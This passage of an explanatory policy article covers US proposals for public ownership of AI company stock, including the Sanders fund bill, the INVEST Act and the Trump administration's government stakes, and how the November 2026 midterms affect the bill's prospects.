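Congress was already considering wider access to investment in private companies. The House passed the INVEST Act in December 2025, and by late August 2026 it was before the Senate. The bill would direct the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to revise the rules on who may invest in these companies, so that people could qualify through financial education or professional experience as well as wealth. It has support from both parties, which the Sanders bill never had, and it would let many more people share in AI's gains without taking stock from anyone. It would also expose them to losses, which were a real concern in the autumn of 2026.

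### Government stakes without a public fund

The Trump administration took a different approach to public ownership. In June, Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support government ownership of stock in AI companies, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). This would extend a strategy the administration was already using in defense, energy, chips and critical minerals. Since January 2025, it had made 30 such deals worth a total of $27 billion, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel.

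The whole portfolio is worth about 0.4% of the $7 trillion Sanders fund. The 5% of OpenAI that the company reportedly offered in July would have been worth more than one and a half times as much as all 30 deals combined.

The more important difference is who gets the income. Sanders wants Congress to spend it on payments or public services. Income from the administration's holdings goes back to the government with no set use, and Schena saw no rule that would direct it to people harmed by AI. If Washington took stakes in AI companies on the same terms, the public would own them only through the government, as it owns federal office buildings. Giving Americans "pieces" of the companies, as Trump has talked about doing, would require a new law or program.

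Trump had also floated a general US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but his administration had made little progress on it by the end of July 2026. Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had gone further and begun to include AI-focused funds in their long-term plans. Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years, thinks one could be a start for the United States, but doubts that Washington has the consensus and discipline to run it well.

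Experts were also voicing concern about jobs more publicly. On July 13, the day after CNBC's report, about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could become far more powerful within ten years. They said the risks included large-scale job displacement and the opportunities included major gains in living standards. They called for AI that complements people, which is compatible with a public fund but does not require one.

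### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. AI was newly prominent in the campaign, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The first two were also prominent in TechRadar's account of the June poll.

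AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the news outlet Transformer. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored AI safety rules did well, but in a year of large Democratic gains, many of the winners would have won anyway. The election therefore gives the new majority little evidence that voters want half of AI companies' stock.

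Republicans will no longer control Congress from January 2027, which removes one obstacle to the Sanders bill. In June, Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while they did. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a stock tax would probably also need a sponsor there, which makes Democratic control of the House particularly useful. But Sanders introduced the bill without any cosponsors, and a Democratic majority would not necessarily support taking a 50% stake in Nvidia.

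President Trump could also veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Trump likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies, so a deal is conceivable. The public stake would probably be closer to OpenAI's 5% than Sanders's 50%.
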